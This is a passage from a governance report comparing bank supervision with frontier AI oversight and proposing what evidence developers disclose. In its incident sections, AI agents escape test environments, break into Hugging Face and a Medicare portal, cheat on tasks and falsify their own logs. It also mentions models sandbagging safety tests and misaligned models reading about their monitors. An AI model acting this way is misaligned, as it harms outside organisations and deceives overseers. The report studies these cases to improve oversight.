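*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish short summaries about the models they use in their own research, and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Some facts, such as whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, could go to officials at once and to the public after a short delay.

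*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a range of options for what embedded evaluators publish. At the cautious end, an evaluator would publish only the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review. In a fuller version, the developer would have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but the evaluator would control the final text, and the developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The fuller version protects readers better than the state laws, which let the developer decide what to redact.

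### What does not carry over from banking

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows heavily from Basel but also lists in detail what does not transfer. Under Mehta's proposal, developers would report dangers in their internal models to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialist groups. Three scores would determine how strict a model's safeguards had to be, much as risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank needs. As a counterpart to Pillar 3, developers would publish their computing use, safety test results and number of incidents.

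Mehta then explains why the comparison is loose. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, so an auditor knows something is wrong if the figures don't match. There is no equivalent check for a model's capabilities. Investors and lenders do not constantly reprice a developer's risk as they do a bank's. AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, while bank supervisors usually have years to watch a credit boom develop. A central bank can lend to the banking system in a crisis, but no authority has an equivalent remedy for an AI system already causing harm across many networks.

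Mehta also anticipates the objection that copied ratios could look rigorous without being reliable, and so give false assurance. Mehta replies that the proposal copies the function of Basel's tools, not their form, and that its scores are estimates to test in a pilot. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but readers may still take a published score for a finished measurement, even if its designer didn't intend that. Investors seem to have made a similar mistake when a Swedish capital requirement moved from one Basel pillar to another. Officials could reduce this danger by collecting new scores privately for a while before anyone publishes them.

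Mehta also warns that a government could use the confidential reports it receives to spy on developers' capabilities, press companies into intelligence work or punish those it disliked. Mehta proposes legal limits on what officials may do with the data, published reports on how they use it, and an expiry date for the scheme unless legislators renew it. The dispute over Executive Order 14409 suggests that this worry is realistic. Bank supervisors can abuse secrecy too, but loan files are of less military interest than an AI model that can break into computers.

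### Who would play the investor's part

Mehta says that AI has no equivalent of the market discipline behind Pillar 3, yet expects scrutiny by peers and the public to make developers comply with the proposed disclosure rules. Such scrutiny may well help, but bad publicity puts weaker and less regular pressure on developers than higher interest rates put on banks.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful. They want pension funds and other large investors to question developers and vote their shares accordingly. They also expect customers to help, because a hospital or a bank has to defend the decisions it makes with AI. They think a developer that can show who checked its model will sell more. They accept that none of this will happen unless buyers and investors insist on answers, and they note that investors have so far rewarded speed.

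Even well-informed investors may care too little about the worst risks. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would bankrupt it and cost other people $5 trillion. Its shareholders' expected loss is $5 billion, while everyone else's is $50 billion. The shareholders have a reason to want some safety, but not to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, even though society would gain from it. Bank creditors also ignore some of the damage that a failure does to others, but Pillar 3 is meant to reveal mainly losses that a bank's own investors may have to bear.

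Customers have a more direct interest in some facts than in others. De Mooy notes that organisations relying on Anthropic's models discovered without warning that a government decision could switch those models off. A hospital would probably pay attention to a notice that officials were about to restrict a model it used, but it has less reason to study the risk that the model might help somebody else build a weapon.

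Researchers could test for market discipline by studying how investors, customers and insurers react to bad news about AI companies. Share prices would show investors' reactions if the companies were listed, and Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Contract renewals and insurance premiums would show how customers and insurers react. The studies should separate news about reliability from news about danger to outsiders. If only news about reliability moved prices and contracts, investors and customers could not replace a supervisor for catastrophic risk.

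### Whether anyone can compare developers

Mehta's main score, effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), shows how hard it would be to give AI developers a common measure like the CET1 ratio. It estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power that went into training the model, adjusted for how effectively the developer used it. A is the model's autonomy compared with the most autonomous system so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is its reach compared with the most widely used model, on the same scale. The table gives invented scores for one model with a C of 10²⁷ operations.

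| Who scores the model, and when | A | R | ECAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| An outside evaluator | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| The same evaluator, after a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 × 10²⁶ |

The developer and the evaluator can both defend their judgements, but one score is four times the other. The last row shows a different problem. The model's score halves because of a rival's actions, although the model is as dangerous as before. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, which may suit an official watching the whole sector. But a member of the public who compared this year's score with last year's would wrongly conclude that the model's danger had changed.

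Basel has had to deal with similar disagreements, because large banks can use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets and some chose favourable assumptions. Under the latest rules, a bank's result must be at least 72.5% of the standard method's result. If the bank's model gives €60 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. Mehta would have developers publish both their own score and one based on standard rules, so that readers could see the gap. This would help only if trained evaluators applied the standard rules consistently.

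Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report their internal models' results on two existing tests of research and programming ability, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They acknowledge that both tests are difficult to run reliably and that the best models may be close to getting almost everything right. Models can also recognise some safety tests and deliberately do worse on them, according to research that Mehta cites. A bank's loan book does not present this problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends common ratings only where the reviews are similar enough in scope and method.

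An experiment could test whether such a comparison is possible by having several independent teams score the same models under the same written rules, without seeing each other's results. If the teams ranked the models very differently, the scores published under a Pillar 3 for AI would mostly reflect the choice of evaluator. If they agreed, researchers would still need to check over the following years whether models with worse scores caused more incidents.

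### Whether the reviewer can act

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the embedded evaluators AI developers have promised lack what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can respond to a problem with increasingly tough measures, up to stopping the bank from doing something. An evaluator with a desk in the developer's office and permission to publish has none of these advantages.

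Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay the reviewers from a common fund and let them stop developers from training above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. A contract could establish this arrangement before any law did. But a developer could withdraw from the contract when a reviewer's decision threatened years of work, so the authors think durable oversight will eventually need legislation.

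Official bodies in the United States do not yet have these powers either. Mehta proposes that CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, run the confidential reporting system, but concedes that neither can currently compel developers to report incidents. Wills assumes a new law that would provide the necessary powers.

Confidentiality keeps evidence from the public, and the public gets something in return only if the reviewer can use that evidence. If a reviewer can do nothing about a serious finding, publishing it may be the only way to put pressure on the developer. The American shutdowns of 2026 raise the opposite problem. The government acted forcefully without published criteria, so outsiders can't judge whether it acted fairly unless they know what it decided. Both problems are reasons to publish outcomes, even where the evidence should stay private.

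Formal powers may achieve little if a supervisor is afraid to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and never used the strongest, but FINMA maintains that it had exhausted its options.

The best evidence would be a record of what happened after each confidential finding: how long it stayed open, whether the developer changed its plans, and whether anyone used or tested the power to stop. A count of stops would be misleading, because a careful developer might need very few. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. If reviewers without binding powers changed as many decisions as reviewers with them, access alone might be enough.

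### Whether publication helps attackers

A detailed public report on an AI safeguard could help someone defeat it, whereas a published CAMELS rating might frighten a bank's depositors but would not help anyone break into the bank. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosures might help both human attackers and misaligned models, meaning models whose aims differ from what their developers intended, to get around safety measures. Unlike the loans a bank examiner reviews, an AI model might read a published description of the system that monitors it.

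The risk depends on how much detail a document contains. An attacker who reads that "outside testers defeated the safeguard in 3 of 20 attempts" learns that an attack is possible, which may encourage more attempts. If the document also included the prompts that worked, the attacker would not have to find them. Kolt and colleagues add that evidence can leak from its intended recipients, so how well a confidential report is protected depends on their security.

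Outside scrutiny can strengthen safeguards, which is a reason to share details with some outsiders. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found flaws in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards after getting access to non-public versions, and the companies used the findings to improve the safeguards. Because the testers had confidential access, these cases support private testing but do not show that publishing the full results would have exposed more flaws.

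An experiment could settle much of this. Three equally skilled teams would try to defeat the same safeguard, one with the full report, one with the public summary, and one with neither. If the team with the summary did no better than the team with neither, the summary would probably be safe to publish. The organisers could repeat the test with the full report after the developer had fixed the flaws, to show how long the details needed to stay secret. They would have to include AI systems among the attackers, since a summary that doesn't help a human expert defeat the safeguard might be enough for a more capable model.

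### Whether a bank run has an AI counterpart

Users of an AI model have no reason to rush to leave before others, as depositors do in a bank run. A company that switches to a rival's model is usually no worse off because others switched first.

In these proposals, the closest counterpart to a bank run is a race between developers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that if one developer disclosed a large shift of computing power towards its own research, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up theirs. Like a depositor, a developer may prefer that nobody rush but fear being the only one to hold back. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the most sensitive figures only to officials or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

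But a bank run starts when people learn that a bank is weak, whereas a race starts when developers learn that a rival is strong. The fear of a race is therefore a reason to be careful with evidence about capabilities, though it gives officials little reason to hide a conclusion that a developer's safeguards are poor. The two kinds of news can overlap, because competitors also learn what is possible when officials warn that a model is dangerously good at finding software flaws. Secrecy may also fail to prevent a race, because developers that cannot see a rival's progress may assume the worst, much as investors guessed at banks' undisclosed guidance.

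A loss of funding would look more like a bank run. Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. If a published safety finding made investors stop financing a company with commitments on that scale, the company could fail quickly, even if it could have fixed the problem. But shareholders can't withdraw their money as depositors can, and a halt in new investment usually unfolds more slowly than a run.

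Researchers could better test whether disclosure speeds up a race if regulators staggered it, publishing some developers' figures a year before others'. They could then see whether competitors sped up more when they could see a rival's figures than when they had to guess. Useful measures would include how much computing power competitors moved to internal research and how long they tested their next models. Staggered disclosure also let researchers study the European add-on. Simply comparing what rivals did before and after one developer revealed a new capability would prove little, because developers are already racing.

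## Where the line could fall for each kind of AI evidence

AI developers routinely publish their safety frameworks, but publishing an unrepaired security flaw could be reckless. It therefore makes more sense to decide on disclosure separately for each kind of evidence than to ask whether oversight as a whole should be secret or open. Most of the evidence can be sorted by asking four questions. These are this report's own synthesis of the arguments about banks and AI developers, and no regulator uses them as a test.

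- Would publication help someone cause harm?
- Can an outsider act on the information?
- Would the source stop supplying it?
- Can readers see that something was withheld?

The risk of helping an attacker is a reason to cut the dangerous detail from a document, but seldom a reason to withhold the whole document. Publication can also do harm by helping a model learn to pass a test, or by prompting a rival developer to speed up because it thinks it is behind.

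A customer who learns of a fault can switch models, another developer can look for the same fault in its own systems, and a legislator can change the law. Keeping information private does little harm if nobody outside can use it.

Whether a source would stop supplying evidence depends largely on the law. Officials with the right powers can demand a test result, but a developer that fears the result can avoid running the test.

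Any evidence kept private raises the question of whether outsiders can see that something is missing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify the contents of a decision record, but never its existence.

Evidence shared privately also needs to go to a body that can handle it. According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body that receives safety reports should be able to protect them, understand them, and respond impartially, with adequate resources and legal authority. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take the reports in their own field.

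| Evidence | Could publication help cause harm? | Who outside could act on it? | Might the source stop supplying it? | Where it could fall | What readers should be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Rarely | Customers, courts, legislators | Not where the law requires one | Public | The subject of each redaction |
| Evaluation scores (contested) | Sometimes, for dangerous skills | Customers, researchers | Developers might run fewer tests | Public, except for a fixed list of dangerous skills | Every test run, including those with private results |
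| Test methods (contested) | Yes, if models or developers can prepare | Researchers | Outside test-writers might | General design public, questions and answers private | How much is private, and until when |
| Full transcripts | Often | A few specialists | Developers might keep fewer logs | Private, but outside researchers can search them | How many exist and how many anyone has checked |
| Security weaknesses | Yes, until repaired | Whoever can repair them or is exposed to them | People who find them might | Private until repaired, then public in outline | The date on which secrecy ends |
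| Internal use of unreleased models (contested) | Sometimes, by speeding up a race | Legislators, organisations exposed to the model | Not where the law requires it | Full account to officials, short summary to the public | Which subjects the summary leaves out |
| Incident notices (contested) | Rarely, if they omit the method | The organisation affected, other developers, customers | Developers might not report near misses | Affected organisation and officials at once, public soon after | What is still unknown |
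| Supervisor's verdict (contested) | Rarely | Customers, investors, legislators | Developers might be less candid | Public once final | Whether the full reasons are private |
| Reasons for the verdict (contested) | Sometimes | Customers, investors, legislators, researchers | Developers might be less candid | Short version public, evidence private | What kind of evidence supports them |

### The contested entries

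Published test scores let customers and researchers compare developers' claims with what their models do. But a high score for a dangerous skill may attract people who want to misuse the model, and developers may drop tests whose published results would embarrass them.

If a developer withholds its biological-weapons score only when the score is bad, readers can infer the bad result from the omission. The developer can avoid this by deciding before the test which scores will stay private. If every developer always sends that score to officials and never publishes it, readers can't infer anything about the result, though they also don't learn of good ones. For all other tests, a complete list of what the developer ran would at least stop it from running ten and mentioning only the six it did well on.

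The Hugging Face breach offers evidence for both sides of the argument about test methods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. According to The Record, OpenAI first explained that its agent had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the test. If so, testers have to hide answers from the models as well as from the people who train them.

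But some of the tasks may have been impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the experts who built the test had suspected that a few were. OpenAI reported that its models reached the same conclusion, which seems to have motivated them to cheat. Outside reviewers can't spot an impossible task in a test they can't see. AI testers could follow school examiners, who face a similar problem and publish the syllabus and old papers but not next year's questions.

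Transcripts, which record what a model read and wrote during a task, are less contested because few people could use them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. If each of the first three incidents had appeared in only one transcript, a researcher who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Publishing a sample is therefore a poor way to reveal rare events, and letting outside researchers search the whole collection in confidence would be better.

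Even the whole collection might mislead them. The OpenAI agents falsified their own activity logs, so a reviewer also needs records that the models can't alter.

Supporters of disclosing internal use can point out that an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Any organisation with computers on the internet may be exposed to such a model without knowing it exists. Opponents worry that details about the model would help rivals or make them hurry.

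Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how long a developer took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. These two figures reveal little about what the model can do. If the model took 90 days to build and the review took 120, readers would learn that checking might be falling behind, but not whether the model was safe, because a long review can still be a bad one. The developer would also publish, in advance, which checks had to be complete before its next major step.

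The supervisor's verdict seems easier to publish than the reasons for it. An order such as "The developer must keep this model off the internet until 1 March" would give an attacker almost no useful information, but it would help customers plan and let legislators see that the supervisor acted. Opponents of publication can argue that officials know little about a new model, may get the verdict wrong, and will hear less from a developer they have criticised in public. Publication need not make officials timid, since American bank regulators issued more orders after Congress required them to make their orders public.

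However, their orders also became more formulaic, and published reasons in AI oversight could too. A supervisor that writes "monitoring was inadequate" protects the evidence but tells readers very little. Publishing the monitoring system's failure rate would tell them much more, but may also encourage attackers. A short fixed list of grounds, such as security, monitoring, testing and management, would at least let readers compare verdicts.

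### Options between secret and public

In a hypothetical example, a developer's unreleased model obtains working passwords for a supplier's system in 7 of 200 test runs by exploiting a fault that the supplier has not yet repaired. There are four ways to tell the public part of this.

| Option | What the public would read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "In some tests the model obtained passwords it should not have had. We have left out how." | The writer can choose soft words |
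| Delay | The full account, 30 days after the supplier repairs the fault | It may come too late to influence how the developer uses the model |
| Aggregation | "Five developers reported 11 such incidents this year." | Nobody knows which developer to question |
| Verdict without its evidence | "The supervisor has barred this model from the internet until it passes a new test." | Readers have to trust the supervisor |

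A summary is harder to slant if it includes a number. Saying that a problem arose "in 7 of 200 runs" gives its frequency without revealing how to reproduce it, while "in some tests" could mean one run or a hundred.

Delayed publication suits security weaknesses because publishing them is much less dangerous once someone has repaired them, but the delay needs a deadline. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), around 400 scientists called in October 2026 for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should "eventually" be public. That wording sets no deadline, so a supplier that never repaired its fault could keep the entry secret forever. The registry could instead publish each entry after the repair or after a year, whichever came first, unless an official extended the secrecy and announced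 the extension.

Aggregation protects developers less than it seems to, because readers can subtract what they already know. If one of the five developers has announced that 10 of the 11 incidents were its own, the last one belongs to one of the other four. A yearly total can still show whether a type of incident is becoming more common, if the developers count incidents the same way.

Readers must trust the supervisor most when it publishes a verdict without its evidence. Another authority or an auditor could read the file and say publicly whether the evidence supported the verdict. The options can also be combined. In the password example, the supervisor could publish its verdict at once, the developer could add a summary the same week, and the full account could follow once the supplier had repaired the fault.

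### The breach of Hugging Face

The public accounts of the July breach do not fully agree. Hugging Face gave the first public notice in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) published its own announcement five days later. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's Reuters report of 24 July, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, draws on Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and unnamed people familiar with the investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out the dates that OpenAI gave in a talk at a security conference.

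| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing have reached the internet | Metz and Stone |
| 4 July | OpenAI deals with an outage that its agents caused, and reports a software flaw to the vendor | Willison |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Satter and colleagues |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an autonomous AI agent system broke in | Hugging Face |
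| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find signs in internal logs that an agent escaped its test environment | Satter and colleagues |
| By about 20 July | Hugging Face has called the FBI | Satter and colleagues |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns from Hugging Face that both are investigating the same attack | Willison |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents its timeline at the conference | Willison |
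| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, which says that staff saw signs in May | Metz and Stone |

The public heard about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. When Hugging Face published its notice, it did not know whose system had broken in and said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face that same day. An incomplete public notice can thus reach the one organisation that holds the missing facts, while a private report to the wrong authority would not. However, Reuters could not establish what made OpenAI search its logs, so the notice may not have been the cause.

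Some claims in early notices turn out to be wrong or incomplete. The Record found that the two companies first gave materially different accounts of the route into Hugging Face's systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* deals with this problem by labelling claims as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. Developers could use the same labels in their own notices, so that they could publish within days and correct the details later without claiming to know more than they did.

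The companies released the rest in stages. On 24 July neither had disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. Wolf gave Reuters the dates. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement (Fortune, 2026). Some of this difference was reasonable, since OpenAI was still investigating its own systems and had promised a full report.

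OpenAI's handling of the May warning signs is harder to excuse. Its technical report appeared 92 days after staff noticed models reaching the internet. In it, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took about two months to understand what the first signs meant, and they think developers should record this interval for every incident.

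Under the sorting test, a short confidential notice to an official in May would have been reasonable. It would not have helped attackers, and the official, if empowered to, could have asked what else the models had reached. The American state laws would probably not have required the notice, because they define an incident by serious harm or a serious increase in risk. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses too.

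Hugging Face might also have wanted a private warning. Around the time of the May signs, the models had begun to find Hugging Face login credentials. If OpenAI had known this and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials. But OpenAI says this activity appears unrelated to the later breach, so a warning might not have prevented the breach.

Even the date when OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated about the hack is disputed. Reuters reported that it was on or around 20 July, but according to OpenAI's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. If developers had to send an official a dated notice whenever they contacted a victim, the official could quickly settle such a dispute by publishing only the date.

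Outside reviewers checked part of OpenAI's account of the incident. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike on what its agents had done to its own network and others, and with the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research on how the models had behaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that METR itself stressed that its review would be brief and would cover a specific set of questions, not the incident's root cause. Readers therefore depend mainly on OpenAI to explain why its controls failed.

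### The Australian Medicare portal

The second incident took longer to reach the authorities. It concerned a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it has three known dates:

- June 2026: the access to the portal took place.
- August 2026: OpenAI learned of it.
- 10 September 2026: OpenAI reported it to the government.

The government therefore heard from OpenAI 72 to 101 days after the access. OpenAI didn't know about the access for at least the first month, and it told the government 10 to 40 days after finding out.

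A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay. A 72-hour deadline, counted from when OpenAI learned of the access, would have required it to report by 3 September at the latest, a week earlier than it did. To shorten the first delay, a developer has to search its logs sooner, and officials can press it to do so only if they know how long its searches take. Each notice should therefore give three dates: when the event happened, when the developer found it, and when the developer told the organisation affected.

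A portal's operator needs to know first, because it can check its records and close any accounts at risk. If it has not noticed the access itself, it can't act until the developer tells it. Other developers need to know next, since their models might be doing the same thing. The public notice can follow a few days later, once the operator has had a chance to secure the system.

The first notice should not wait until every question has an answer. Patients would want to know whether anyone had read their records, and "we do not know yet" is a more useful reply than silence. A developer might object that an early notice would alarm people about an event that turned out to be harmless. That is a good reason to word the notice carefully, but it does not justify leaving the decision to disclose to the developer, which has the most to lose from publicity.

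### What an international panel could say

Australia's government and an American library of AI models could each see only their own part of these events. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the evidence across borders. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026.

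*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or how soon it might happen, and it listed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

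The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that its findings do not need UN approval. That protects the panel from one kind of pressure, but the panel still depends on what companies choose to disclose. Even METR's investigation relied on OpenAI's cooperation. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues had already complained in July, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), that the panel's first report left unclear how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

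The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good reason to give the panel confidential records from many developers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Their expertise would help, but the panel would still need the records.

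Bank supervisors share such records under Core Principle 3, which limits how the records can be used and requires the supplier's permission. Those terms would make the panel almost useless, because it supervises nobody and exists to publish. The panel would need an agreement that let it use the evidence for public assessments while keeping the records private. The Basel Committee already does something similar when it uses banks' non-public data to grade a country's rules and publishes the grade without the data.

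Under such an agreement, the panel could make at least three kinds of statement:

- **Coverage:** "We read unredacted incident records from five developers. Two others refused."
- **Consistency:** "The records support the published account of the incident, except that staff noticed the first signs earlier."
- **Patterns:** "At two of the five developers, more than 30 days passed between the first signs of an incident and the discovery of its cause."

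The panel could not quote the records, name a developer without its consent, or explain how an agent got past a safeguard. It would also have to choose its statistics carefully. Suppose the delays at the five developers were 3, 8, 20, 41 and 55 days. Anyone who knew the Hugging Face timeline would recognise the 55, so the panel should not publish the longest delay. The median of 20 days would be safer. If the panel reported that two developers took more than 30 days, readers who knew the timeline would have some reason to suspect each of the other four developers, but could not tell which was the second.

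The supplier's right to refuse permission is the hardest term to adapt, because a developer could use it to remove unfavourable findings. The agreement could specify in advance what kinds of statement the panel may make, and let the developer object only on the grounds that a sentence would reveal a secret or help an attacker. If the panel then removed the sentence, it would tell readers.

Developers might still decline to take part, and the panel's published mandate gives it no power to demand records. Governments could require developers to supply those records, but some governments would hesitate to send details of powerful hacking tools to experts from rival countries. The panel could begin by collecting dates, numbers of incidents and who had the authority to stop a test. Those facts would be of little use to a spy, and with them the panel could have said in September whether OpenAI's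 two-month delay was unusual.
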